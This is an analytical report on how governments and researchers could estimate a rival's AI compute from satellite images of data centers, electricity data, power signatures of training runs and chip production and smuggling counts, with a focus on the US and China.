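Epoch AI's dataset began with 13 American sites. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), those sites held about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, or roughly 15 percent of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered worldwide. Thirteen months later, on December 3, 2026, the dataset's share had risen to 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent, even though the world's stock of chips had been growing fast.

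The interval is wide because the group has to compare its sites with an uncertain estimate of all the chips ever sold. Even at the interval's upper end, a fifth of the world's AI compute is outside the group's sites. Much of that may be spread across obscure sites of less than 100 megawatts. The group also leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024, and most of its sites are in the United States.

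### Measuring Huawei's campus at Horinger

The American organization Epoch AI's study of Huawei's Horinger campus is a good public example of American analysts measuring Chinese hardware. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) used commercial satellite images sharp enough to show individual cooling units. The campus has a western, a southern and a northern zone.

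The three-story buildings have almost the same shape in all three zones, but the cooling equipment on their roofs differs. Roofs in the southern zone are crowded with cooling towers and chillers. In the northern zone, one building has three towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbor has no visible cooling. This had not changed for at least six months, so the builders were probably not just waiting for a delivery. The analysts concluded that the northern buildings are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left them out of the power estimate. For the four remaining buildings, two in the south and two in the west, the cooling model gave a combined IT power of 286 megawatts.

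They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. In one image, what seems to be condensed water vapor is visible above a cooling tower. In another, several fans have colored "ghosts" around them. A satellite camera can record different colors at slightly different moments, so a turning fan appears in a different position in each color. Three of the buildings showed signs that they were running. The fourth looked finished, but a local government notice suggested that it was not yet in use in September 2026, and the analysts expect it to start in December.

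To estimate power in use, Epoch AI multiplied cooling capacity by about 76 percent, the reported share of racks occupied across the wider Horinger development area. This lowers the estimate to 216 megawatts for all four buildings and 170 for the three that are running. The occupancy figure could not have come from satellite images, and it covers the whole area, so Huawei's own halls might be much fuller or emptier.

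To identify the chips, Cottier and Bye matched each building's opening date with their estimates of Huawei's sales, allowing four months between sale and use. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to around 0.76 H100e, and 8,000 of the older 910B. The total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They consider this plausible because these 910Cs would be only 11 percent of all those sold. This check on the total is useful but not fully independent, since they used the same sales data to choose the chips.

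The interval puts Horinger at 3 to 13 percent of the compute of Colossus 2, so an American government could safely conclude that this site does not rival the largest American one. But the images could not show whether Huawei had broken a rule against clusters above 100,000 H100e, because the interval extends well to either side of that limit.

The dates are uncertain too. Building 5 was almost complete in an image from May 12, 2026, and running in one from August 18. Its opening raised the campus's estimated compute from 41,000 to 81,000 H100e, but the analysts can only place the increase within those 14 weeks. Epoch AI had seven high-resolution images of Horinger covering almost three years. A government that photographs the site every few days would date the change much more precisely.

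Chinese documents also filled many of the gaps. Huawei's publications indicate that the campus uses servers for training and running large models, and a local announcement gave the completion date of one building. If China began to treat AI compute as a military secret, both kinds of document might disappear.

### What the roof still hides

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking compute. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they doubted that analysts could determine the number of chips, their type or the power they draw. The Federation agrees that no image will show the chips, but argues that analysts can still make broad estimates of capacity from visible equipment.

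Later work has largely answered them on power. Analysts can usually estimate IT power from cooling equipment to within a factor of 1.4, which is enough to tell a 100-megawatt site from a 300-megawatt one. An operator can do little to make a site look smaller by leaving out cooling equipment, because the chips would overheat. It could make a site look larger by installing more cooling than it needs, which might suit a state that wants to seem further ahead than it is.

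The objection still holds for chips. A site's opening date helps identify its chips only if the owner installs the ones it is known to be buying. American export controls restrict the sale of the best Nvidia chips to China, and Cottier and Bye assume that Huawei uses its own. If the three running buildings at Horinger held smuggled chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, the same 170 megawatts would support about 200,000 H100e, two and a half times the estimate and well outside its interval. Huawei has strong reasons to use its own chips, but a secret government project might not.

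Even for American sites, analysts rely on what owners choose to reveal. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI based an early count of 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 partly on tweets by Elon Musk. A site's users are often secret too, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from others under private contracts.

### Heat and radar

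Ordinary satellite images can show that a building looks finished, but the visible signs that it is running, such as vapor and blurred fans, are unreliable. Thermal infrared sensors detect heat directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for buildings whose temperature stays within a narrow range all day, because the chips inside run and need cooling around the clock.

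The sharpest commercial thermal images have pixels of 3.5 meters, which is too coarse to show small fans but fine enough to distinguish a data hall from its substation. The British company SatVu (2025) published one of a large bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas, which shows heat from the cooling systems, the substations and the most heavily loaded equipment. SatVu launched another satellite with the same resolution, HotSat-2, in March 2026. Heat alone does not distinguish a bitcoin mine like Rockdale from a data center training AI, because both turn large amounts of electricity into heat that looks the same.

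Thermal images can help analysts tell whether a data center is running. In a survey by SynMax, a company that tracks energy infrastructure, one 50-megawatt unit at a data center in Vineland had a reported startup date of October 2025. Its cooling equipment was already on the roof, so it might have looked operational in ordinary photographs. The thermal images showed a uniformly cold roof, and SynMax concluded that the unit was not yet running. But SynMax used a drone, which flies much lower than a satellite and gets sharper images.

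Estimating how much power a data center uses from its heat is harder than telling whether it is running. Masley, a blogger who has criticized claims that data centers warm the land around them, points out that satellites measure surface temperature, and that a building can look hotter than the surrounding fields simply because it is a building. Taking images at night would reduce the effect of sunshine. But much of a data center's heat leaves as warm air or water vapor and doesn't show up in the roof's temperature, so counting fans is still the better way to estimate power, and thermal images can help show whether the fans are in use.

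Radar satellites send out their own microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. In rainy regions, where an analyst may wait weeks for a clear ordinary image, radar can track the construction of large structures in the meantime. It cannot show a building's temperature or the chips inside, and the Federation lists its use on data centers as a subject for future research. For now, radar would mainly provide a more regular record of construction.

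### Who can take the pictures

A standoff such as MAIM requires both governments to see each other's sites, and China can almost certainly see American ones. Recent evidence comes from military targets. *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Chang Guang Satellite Technology trained software to recognize military objects and sold Iran a satellite, which Iran used to target American bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), another Chinese company, MizarVision, claims to have located American weapons in the Middle East before the 2026 fighting with Iran and to have exposed the refueling patterns of aircraft carrier groups. The company does not disclose where its images come from, so its claims don't prove that Chinese satellites took them.

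Data centers are easier to observe by satellite than aircraft carriers because they never move and take years to build. American companies also announce many of them, and Epoch AI publishes annotated images of the largest. Chinese analysts could start with this public information and use their own satellites for the sites it leaves out.

Both governments have their own satellites, but independent analysts depend on private companies. Epoch AI buys high-resolution images from vendors such as Vantor and Airbus. A recent image can cost hundreds to several thousand dollars, which limits how often a small organization can buy one. Vendors can also refuse to sell images, and governments may eventually require them to. Ullah, a scholar of international security at the University of the Punjab, argues that the use of commercial images in the Iran war will eventually lead to restrictions, and that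 an international agreement on the military use of such images would need China's participation.

If the vendors withheld their images of Chinese data centers, outside researchers would have to rely on free Sentinel-2 images. They could still see land being cleared and roofs being built, but they could no longer count cooling units, because a single pixel in those images is nearly twice as wide as one of the big cooling fans at Omaha. The public would then have little way to check a government's claim that a rival had built something dangerous.

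## Checking a site against electricity data

Satellite images of Huawei's Horinger campus showed enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computers, but Epoch AI had to assume how much of that capacity was in use. A meter on the campus's power lines would have measured how much power it was drawing. Analysts can use electricity data to estimate the most computing a known site could do and to confirm that the site is running. Frequent enough readings also give some idea of what the chips are doing.

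### The connection as an upper limit

A data center cannot draw more power than its lines, transformers and switchboards can carry. Circuit breakers enforce this quickly. Meta's engineers write that a main switchboard may trip after a minute at 15 percent above its rating (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*). An analyst who knows the size of the connection can therefore work out a ceiling:

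Maximum H100e = (grid connection + on-site generation) ÷ peak PUE × H100e per megawatt of IT power

The last term causes the most trouble. Meta's planners calculated that a 150-megawatt site could run 108,000 H100s or 86,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200s. Each GB200 does 2.4 times the training work of an H100, so the GB200s provide 1.9 times as much computing from the same power supply. Part of that gain comes from limiting each GB200 to 960 watts instead of 1,200, which slows the chips slightly but leaves power for more of them. At 1,200 watts, the site could run only 74,000 GB200s, with 1.7 times the computing of the H100s.

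To set an upper limit on a site's computing power, the analyst has to assume the most efficient chips the owner could have, including smuggled ones. A 130-megawatt connection with a peak PUE of 1.3 leaves 100 megawatts for computers. That is enough for 124,000 H100e at the ratio of computing power to electricity that Epoch AI found for Stargate Abilene, but only 48,000 at Horinger's ratio.

Actual use may be well below the ceiling, because owners often arrange connections for buildings they have not finished. The ceiling can be too low if the analyst misses a generator. Gas turbines are large enough to see from above, and the analyst has to add their capacity to the total. A data center inside the fence of an ordinary power station is harder to spot, and Wasil and colleagues list this as a way to evade energy monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten consider off-grid generation a fairly easy way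 to defeat power monitoring at any scale. They add that American policies encouraging data centers to bring their own power may make off-grid generation look normal.

On-site generation can still appear in official records. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) collects output figures from nearly every American power plant. EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) describes five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania whose combined output rose sharply from 2021, when cryptocurrency miners moved in. The plants also began using a larger share of their electricity on site. But EIA's analysts already knew about the miners from press articles and company reports, so the case doesn't show that they could have found the miners from the output figures alone.

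### Who can get the data

| Source | What it shows | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission lines and substations | Rough size of the connection | Anyone with sharp satellite images |
| Connection requests and permits | Planned capacity and timing | Often public in the United States |
| Utility meter records | Power a site actually draws | The utility and its government; a rival only by spying |
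| Regional load statistics | Total demand across an area | Anyone, in varying detail |
| On-site turbines | Capacity beyond the grid connection | Anyone with sharp satellite images |

Power lines are the most dependable of these for a rival. Scher and colleagues note that large sites need large transmission lines, and they doubt that any big data center has buried ones today. But an old industrial site may have had a large connection for decades. Two cryptocurrency mines in Rockdale, Texas, are on the site of a former aluminum smelter, and their operators estimate that each could need up to 500 megawatts.

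Requests to connect to the grid come earlier than meter records but greatly overstate what developers will build. According to EIA, the Texas grid operator had requests for 41 gigawatts of new cryptocurrency mining and had approved planning studies for only 9 gigawatts. Meter records are far better evidence because they show what a site uses. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state could obtain grid data by espionage or place its own devices to measure activity on the grid.

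The United States publishes much more detailed official electricity statistics than China. EIA reports generation plant by plant and runs an hourly monitor of demand on the American grid. China's National Energy Administration publishes monthly national consumption by broad sector, such as industry and services, but China has no public counterpart to EIA's plant reports. A Chinese analyst can therefore look for an unexplained rise in generation at a single American power station, while an American analyst would need intelligence sources to do the same for China.

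Neither government routinely publishes individual customers' electricity use, so neither side can learn a particular data center's load from official statistics alone. These statistics work better for national questions. Wasil and colleagues point out that economists have compared China's energy use with its reported economic growth and concluded that the growth figures may be exaggerated. An error in a country's growth rate involves far more electricity than one data center uses.

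### Where a 100-megawatt cluster gets lost

Suppose a state builds a cluster with 100 megawatts of IT power. Cooling and other overhead bring its draw to about 130 megawatts, the figure that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives for 100,000 H100s.

Making a metric ton of aluminum takes roughly 14 megawatt-hours of electricity, so a smelter that produces 250,000 tons a year draws about 400 megawatts around the clock, three times as much as the cluster. The local utility would almost certainly notice either one. But from load figures alone, it might mistake the cluster for a small smelter, because both draw nearly constant power day and night.

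The table compares the cluster with larger loads. The state figure comes from EIA, which compares 25 terawatt-hours a year to the consumption of a state such as Utah or West Virginia. The province figure is a round number that several of China's largest provinces exceed. The last column assumes that a grid operator's forecast is typically off by 2 percent.

| Compared with | Average load (MW) | Cluster's share | 2 percent error (MW) |
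|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminum smelter | 400 | 33% | 8 |
| Small US state | 2,900 | 4.5% | 58 |
| Large Chinese province | 50,000 | 0.26% | 1,000 |
| United States | 450,000 | 0.03% | 9,000 |

In the small state, the cluster's demand is more than twice the usual error and continues after a heat wave or cold spell has passed, so an attentive analyst would notice it. In the large province, the error is nearly eight times the cluster's demand. Averaging over many months would remove much of the weather's effect, but not the effect of growth. If the province's demand rises by 5 percent a year, it grows by the cluster's demand every 19 days.

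Even Colossus 2, with 946 megawatts of IT power, would only slightly exceed the province's forecasting error. Regional statistics are therefore a poor way to search for data centers in a big industrial region. Electricity data is more useful for checking a suspected site on a small or isolated grid, or when a spy can supply figures for a single substation.

Smaller clusters are hard to identify even from a utility's own records. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a utility can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but the load could belong to a chip factory, a paper mill or a university campus. A 1-megawatt load looks like a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse, and a 100-kilowatt load looks like any of millions of American businesses. The two authors still see value in combining power data with images, because a building that looks ordinary from above may draw far more electricity than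 its neighbors.

### How officials found the cryptocurrency mines

The United States has already had to track down a large computing load at home. Cryptocurrency miners run warehouses of specialized computers around the clock, and their numbers grew quickly after 2019, especially once China cracked down on mining in 2021. By February 2024, EIA had identified 137 American mines. The 101 with power figures had an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, equal to 2.3 percent of the country's average demand. They averaged about 100 megawatts each, close to the size of the cluster in the example.

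EIA's analysts found the mines through trade publications, company financial reports, news articles, internet searches and mining companies' answers to members of Congress, not by noticing unexplained demand. They had both location and capacity for only 52 mines. They separately estimated mining's total electricity use in 2023 at 25 to 91 terawatt-hours, based on a model of global Bitcoin mining. The difference equals an average load of about 7,500 megawatts, enough for more than 50 of the example clusters.

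The utilities presumably knew about their large new customers, but nobody had combined their records. EIA planned to do so with a mandatory monthly survey, then discontinued it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* still lists better counting and tracking of mines as an option for the federal government.

A government intent on finding AI sites would put in more effort than EIA did. It could compel its own utilities to help, but not those in a rival country, where a site's owner would also have more reason to hide than a mining company that reports to shareholders. Most of EIA's leads came from what companies and journalists had published, and a secret military project would produce few of those leads.

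### Telling training from serving

Large training runs make electricity demand rise and fall in an unusual pattern, because thousands of chips repeatedly calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results. A chip may use close to its maximum power while calculating and little more than its idle power while waiting. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) includes readings from a real training job on H100 servers, in which most of the variation repeated between 0.2 and 3 times a second. The paper reports that the swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts.

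In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, issued its highest level of alert over sudden changes in load from computing. It had observed sudden drops in demand and significant oscillations within seconds, according to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026). *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports that in some events more than 1,000 megawatts of computing load disappeared from the grid in seconds. The alert also covers cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centers, so not every event involved AI training.

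Serving a finished model to users produces a different pattern of power use from training. Requests arrive at different times and companies spread them over smaller groups of servers, so the chips' power use doesn't rise and fall together. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) states that serving does not create the repeated site-wide fluctuations that training does. Its load instead follows users' daily activity. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (Majumder, Yu and Xie, 2026) found, in a simulation based on 44 million requests to Microsoft's cloud, that demand rose from midday into the evening and was higher on weekdays than at weekends.

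Hourly readings are enough to show the daily cycle of serving, but a meter has to take more than one reading a second to show the rhythm of training. Choukse and colleagues note that utilities compare planned and actual electricity use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, during which a training run may go through hundreds of cycles.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, worked out how good the meter would have to be. They simulated the power use of a data center where one large job, either training or serving, used 90 percent of the computers' power and small jobs used the rest. Their software looks for power rising and falling about once a second and tracks this rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. In five-minute recordings, it detected 96 percent or more of the training runs with at least two readings a second, but only 33 percent with one reading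 a second.

The software also raised a false alarm in 1 percent of the recordings without a large training run. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a site with no such run would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from a whole day, which cut the false alarms to about one in a thousand per site. They also tested eight ways of disguising a run. Even with a day of evidence, the most effective one escaped detection in 13 percent of cases, but it nearly doubled the compute needed in a small real training test.

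These results are promising for a meter at the site's entrance, but they come from simulated power data, and a rival government would need an agent or an agreement to install the meter. The software detects a regular rhythm in power use, and some other computing jobs, such as processing a large batch of questions offline, can produce a similar one.

Owners also have an innocent reason to remove the rhythm, since the swings can damage power equipment. At Meta's 150-megawatt site, engineers filled the pauses with dummy calculations that used up to about 800 watts per chip. This removed the training pulses from the site's load and slowed the training job by less than 3 percent. Batteries can do the same while wasting less computing. *EasyRider* (2026) describes a rack power supply that turns a sudden 80 percent drop in power draw into a gradual change over tens of seconds. Batteries elsewhere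 may be less effective. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) cites a finding that one type offsets only 40 to 60 percent of the fluctuations.

If grid operators require data centers to smooth their power demand, the clearest outward sign of training will fade at honest and secret sites alike. Mixed workloads also obscure the daily pattern. Majumder and colleagues found that when users' requests shared chips with jobs that could wait, those jobs ran during quiet hours, and total demand was flatter than for either kind of work alone. A steady load might come from smoothed training, from a chatbot service that runs other jobs at night, or from thousands of AI systems doing research around the clock, the activity that Hendrycks and colleagues fear most.

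### What a power reading leaves open

Even a perfect meter gives only a loose estimate of how much computing a site has done. The power a chip draws is roughly

Power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

and the operator can change the first term. It depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, none of which the meter can see. A small amount of costly computing can produce the same reading as a large amount of cheap computing.

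Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much undeclared work an operator could hide from power readings on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of what the machine could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work may use a faster format. This is a theoretical bound, but a schedule they tested hid at least 41 percent. The bound fell to about 6 percent when they assumed a verifier with much greater access, including the ability to rerun the declared work.

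A rival with only a power reading can't tell whether a site has passed a limit such as 10^26 FLOP. It can infer that a site drawing 130 megawatts for a month had enough power for a training run of that size, but the owner might instead have spent the month serving customers or training several smaller models.

Power data also cannot show which model a company is training or how capable it is. Two runs on the same chips can draw nearly identical power even if one uses much better data and methods and produces a far stronger model. To tell such runs apart, a state needs a source inside the project, access to its computers, or the finished model.

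## Counting chips from factory to owner

Chip counts, unlike power meters, are useful even when analysts don't know which site to watch, because every AI chip in a hidden data center came from one of the very few factories that can make them. Analysts estimate how many chips the manufacturers have made and subtract those whose owners or locations they know. The remainder, called the chip balance, is an upper limit on how much computing anyone could be hiding.

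### Why so few companies matter

An AI chip combines one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the dies busy. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only three firms produce HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC makes almost all advanced dies and dominates the packaging that joins them to the memory. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands builds.

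A secret factory is unlikely to make the count wrong soon. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that plants for frontier AI chips are too large and complex to build in secret, and they expect this to remain true for some years. If much weaker chips became dangerous, a secret plant would be easier to build, but it would still be easier to find than the small data centers it supplied.

Analysts can also check one count against another. A designer can't sell more chips than TSMC has packaged, or more than the memory makers have supplied memory for. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a database that tracks how much advanced logic, memory and packaging the leading designers use. American officials can get better records than Chinese officials can, since most of these suppliers are in countries that cooperate with American export controls.

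### Working out the balance

Nobody publishes a complete count of AI chips produced, so Epoch AI estimates production from revenue. Nvidia reports its AI computing revenue every quarter and comments on which products sold best. Epoch AI splits that revenue among the chip types and divides each share by that chip's average price. Nvidia's AI computing revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, which would have been 3.6 million chips if it had sold only H100s and H200s at about $28,000 each. The full calculation also accounts for cheaper chips designed for China and the more expensive Blackwell generation. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI estimates how much Google pays its supplier, Broadcom, and divides that by an estimated price per chip.

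The next step is to find the owners. Nvidia has said that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue, and financial analysts estimate how much each of them buys. Google kept practically all its TPUs through 2025, so those are easy to assign. Koopmanschap and Barten put Epoch AI's results together as follows. (They describe the figures as numbers of chips, but Epoch AI's totals are in H100e.)

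| At the end of 2025 | H100e | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sold worldwide | 20.2 million | 100% |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Left over | 4.5 million | 22% |
| Of which, Chinese customers as a group | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Of which, everyone else | 3.36 million | 17% |

According to press coverage quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, Epoch AI has since raised the Chinese figure slightly, to 1.16 million, and puts it at about 244,000 at the start of 2024. With chip sales still growing fast, the world total has probably more than doubled since the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in one recent quarter. If most were TPUv7s, they added more computing power than Chinese companies had officially acquired in four years.

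Most of the 3.36 million H100e in the last row probably belong to ordinary businesses. Epoch AI thinks smaller cloud companies may own most of the unassigned Nvidia chips. Another large group is "sovereign AI" projects, which national governments promote but companies usually own. But Koopmanschap and Barten note that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

A stricter balance subtracts only the chips at known sites. Epoch AI's map covers about 46 percent of the world's AI compute, so more than half would be left over.

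### How errors pile up in the remainder

The remainder is the difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either can exceed it. Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's shipments can be checked against figures from the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He disclosed that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation chips (H100s and H200s) and 3 million Blackwells outside China. Epoch AI's model had given estimates of 4.3 million and 2.54 million.

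That is good agreement for an estimate built from revenue. But the 460,000 missing Blackwells, at about 2.5 H100e each, amount to 1.15 million H100e, roughly as much as Epoch AI attributes to all of China. The 300,000 extra Hoppers offset only about a quarter of that shortfall.

A gap between the chips sold and the chips found running can also have innocent causes. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to a server assembler, and the server may take weeks or months to reach its owner and start running. Epoch AI estimates that the American cloud company CoreWeave held about 79,000 chips at the end of 2025 that were waiting for power. An analyst comparing CoreWeave's purchases with its working data centers would find a gap the size of several secret clusters. Epoch AI's sales totals also include chips that have since worn out, though sales have grown so fast that old chips are only a small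 part of the total.

### Smuggled chips

American export controls have restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia's records show who bought a chip, but the buyer may have passed it on. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by late 2025. Nvidia's own catalog of the servers at Megaspeed's sites accounted for the equivalent of about 86,000. The remaining 50,000 or so may have gone to China, although nobody has proved it.

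Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total in two ways. On the export side, it collects indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025, which described about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of this. One involves Megaspeed, and the other involves a group at the American server maker Supermicro whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers.

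The analysts reduced the figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. They then increased it to account for undetected smuggling. They assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling is detected, with a middle value of 25 percent, partly because investigators detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100e.

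The Chinese-side estimate starts from the number of sellers. Chinese law doesn't forbid the sale of chips that the United States restricts, so vendors advertise online and talk to reporters. The model multiplies the number of vendors in 2024, between 38 and 150, by the 204 to 12,000 chips that each might sell in a year. With a similar calculation for 2025 and an allowance for buyers who bypass the market, the median estimate is 700,000 H100e.

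Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The difference between the low and high ends is enough to fill about 130 clusters of 10,000 H100e, so an American analyst can't rule out even one hidden cluster of that size by counting chips.

The evidence is also weakest for a government buying chips for a secret project, the kind of buyer that would matter most in a standoff. Epoch AI assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips go through vendors and brokers, whom journalists can find because they advertise for customers. A government would be more likely to set up its own front company and buy nothing on the open market.

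Earlier estimates changed a good deal as new cases surfaced. In late 2023 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought the smuggling trade was small but likely to grow. Two of its researchers, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, later estimated that smugglers had brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk extended their method to 2025 and arrived at a cumulative 452,000 H100e. The indictment in the Supermicro case raised its median for 2025 alone by 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000.

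Trade statistics offer a more independent check, because the exporting and importing countries both record the same shipment. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though differences in how customs officers classify goods might explain some of it. This method depends on China continuing to publish its import records.

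Individual shipments are much harder to trace. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that were diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 450 chips, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's median count.

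C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, often as part of much larger contracts. Most of these buyers have ties to the Chinese government and its defense industry. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, so they are more useful for identifying routes and buyers than for estimating a total.

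On December 3, 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he denied knowingly selling restricted chips to anyone who would divert them and said he had not believed that Megaspeed was doing so. He also said that no company could stop smuggling alone.

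Huang's admission makes the smuggling reports hard to dispute, but it barely narrows the range. If Nvidia can't say where all its chips went, a rival government working from Nvidia's sales figures will have even less success. Huang described a new Nvidia technology, Fleet Intelligence, meant to help detect smuggling. Chips that report their own location might eventually do more.

### Planned chips in Xinjiang

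In July 2025 Bloomberg News reported on plans for 39 data centers in and around Xinjiang, in western China. According to official approvals and company documents, the data centers would use more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. If those were all H100s at a single site, the cluster would be large enough for satellites to find without trouble. Spread evenly over the 39 sites, they would come to about 3,000 each, too few for satellites to find reliably.

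The documents showed what companies intended to install, but the reporters couldn't confirm that the companies had obtained the chips. A developer may name the best hardware to win approval or attract investors, then settle for something else or build nothing. An analyst who adds all 115,000 chips to the balance could therefore overstate China's compute. If some did arrive, the smuggling estimates may already include them, and the analyst would be counting them twice.

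Satellite images could confirm only that the builders had finished the halls and their cooling. To show that the planned Nvidia chips had arrived, an analyst would need a delivery record, a photograph from inside or a source among the staff.

### Chips made in China

Nvidia's accounts and foreign customs records do not cover chips that Chinese companies make for Chinese buyers. These chips now make up a large part of China's stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper, after the United States tightened controls on Nvidia's H20.

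Huawei does not publish how many AI chips it makes, and outside estimates for 2025 differ widely. SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 Ascend 910Bs and 653,000 of the more powerful 910Cs. The brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department put the total at only 200,000 Ascend chips, though it may have counted only those made entirely within China. If a 910B counts as roughly 0.35 H100e and a 910C as 0.76, the three estimates come to about 550,000, 390,000 and at most 150,000 H100e.

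Epoch AI puts Huawei's output for the year at 530,000 H100 equivalents, with an interval of 450,000 to 620,000. It relies most on SemiAnalysis's estimate, which is the most detailed. The other two estimates both fall outside Epoch AI's interval, so the interval probably understates how uncertain outsiders should be.

Chips are hard to trace partly because Huawei has used foreign dies, and a chipmaker may not know who its real customer is. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites an estimate that TSMC made and shipped more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies to Huawei's shell companies after export controls prohibited this. TSMC says it has complied with the rules. Each 910C contains two dies, so 2 million would be enough for a million chips, and Huawei could stockpile the dies and assemble the chips later.

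Even if American intelligence learned exactly how many silicon wafers a Chinese factory had processed, it would still have to estimate how many usable dies came out, because only some of the dies on each wafer work. Blablová and Rahman report that this share was below 50 percent at SMIC, China's leading manufacturer, compared with 90 percent at TSMC for similar chips.

HBM supply lets analysts put a firmer upper limit on their estimates of Huawei's output, because Huawei can't complete an AI chip without HBM and Chinese companies make little of it. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output of computing power would stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply that year, it would reach only about 11 percent. For 2026, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

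DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese vendors will ship 2.12 million high-end AI chips in 2026, more than double the 2025 number, and hold about 13 percent of the world market. Huawei accounts for over half. Even if its chips are no better than the 910C, they would add about 800,000 H100e in one year. An American analyst can therefore be confident that Huawei won't catch Nvidia soon and still be unsure of Huawei's output by hundreds of thousands of H100e.

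Some Chinese companies reveal much more than Huawei. Cambricon, which is listed in Shanghai, said in its annual report that it made 127,673 chips in 2025 and sold 117,436. Epoch AI excluded the small, cheap chips that Cambricon sells for other devices and arrived at about 110,000 data center chips, or 29,000 H100e. Several other Chinese chip makers plan to list their shares, and ChinaTalk expects their prospectuses to improve the count. A chip maker that worked only for the military would not have to publish such figures, because it would have no shareholders to inform.

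### Two routes to 2.8 million

ChinaTalk tried to estimate all the compute that China can use, in two articles by different analysts who did not compare numbers until they had finished. Aqib Zakaria added up the supply:

| Source of compute | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
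| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Excluding chips rented in other countries, the total is about 1.8 million. Adding Epoch AI's official Chinese figure to its median estimate of smuggled chips gives nearly the same total. The two totals are not independent, however, because Zakaria used Epoch AI's data for legal imports and for Huawei.

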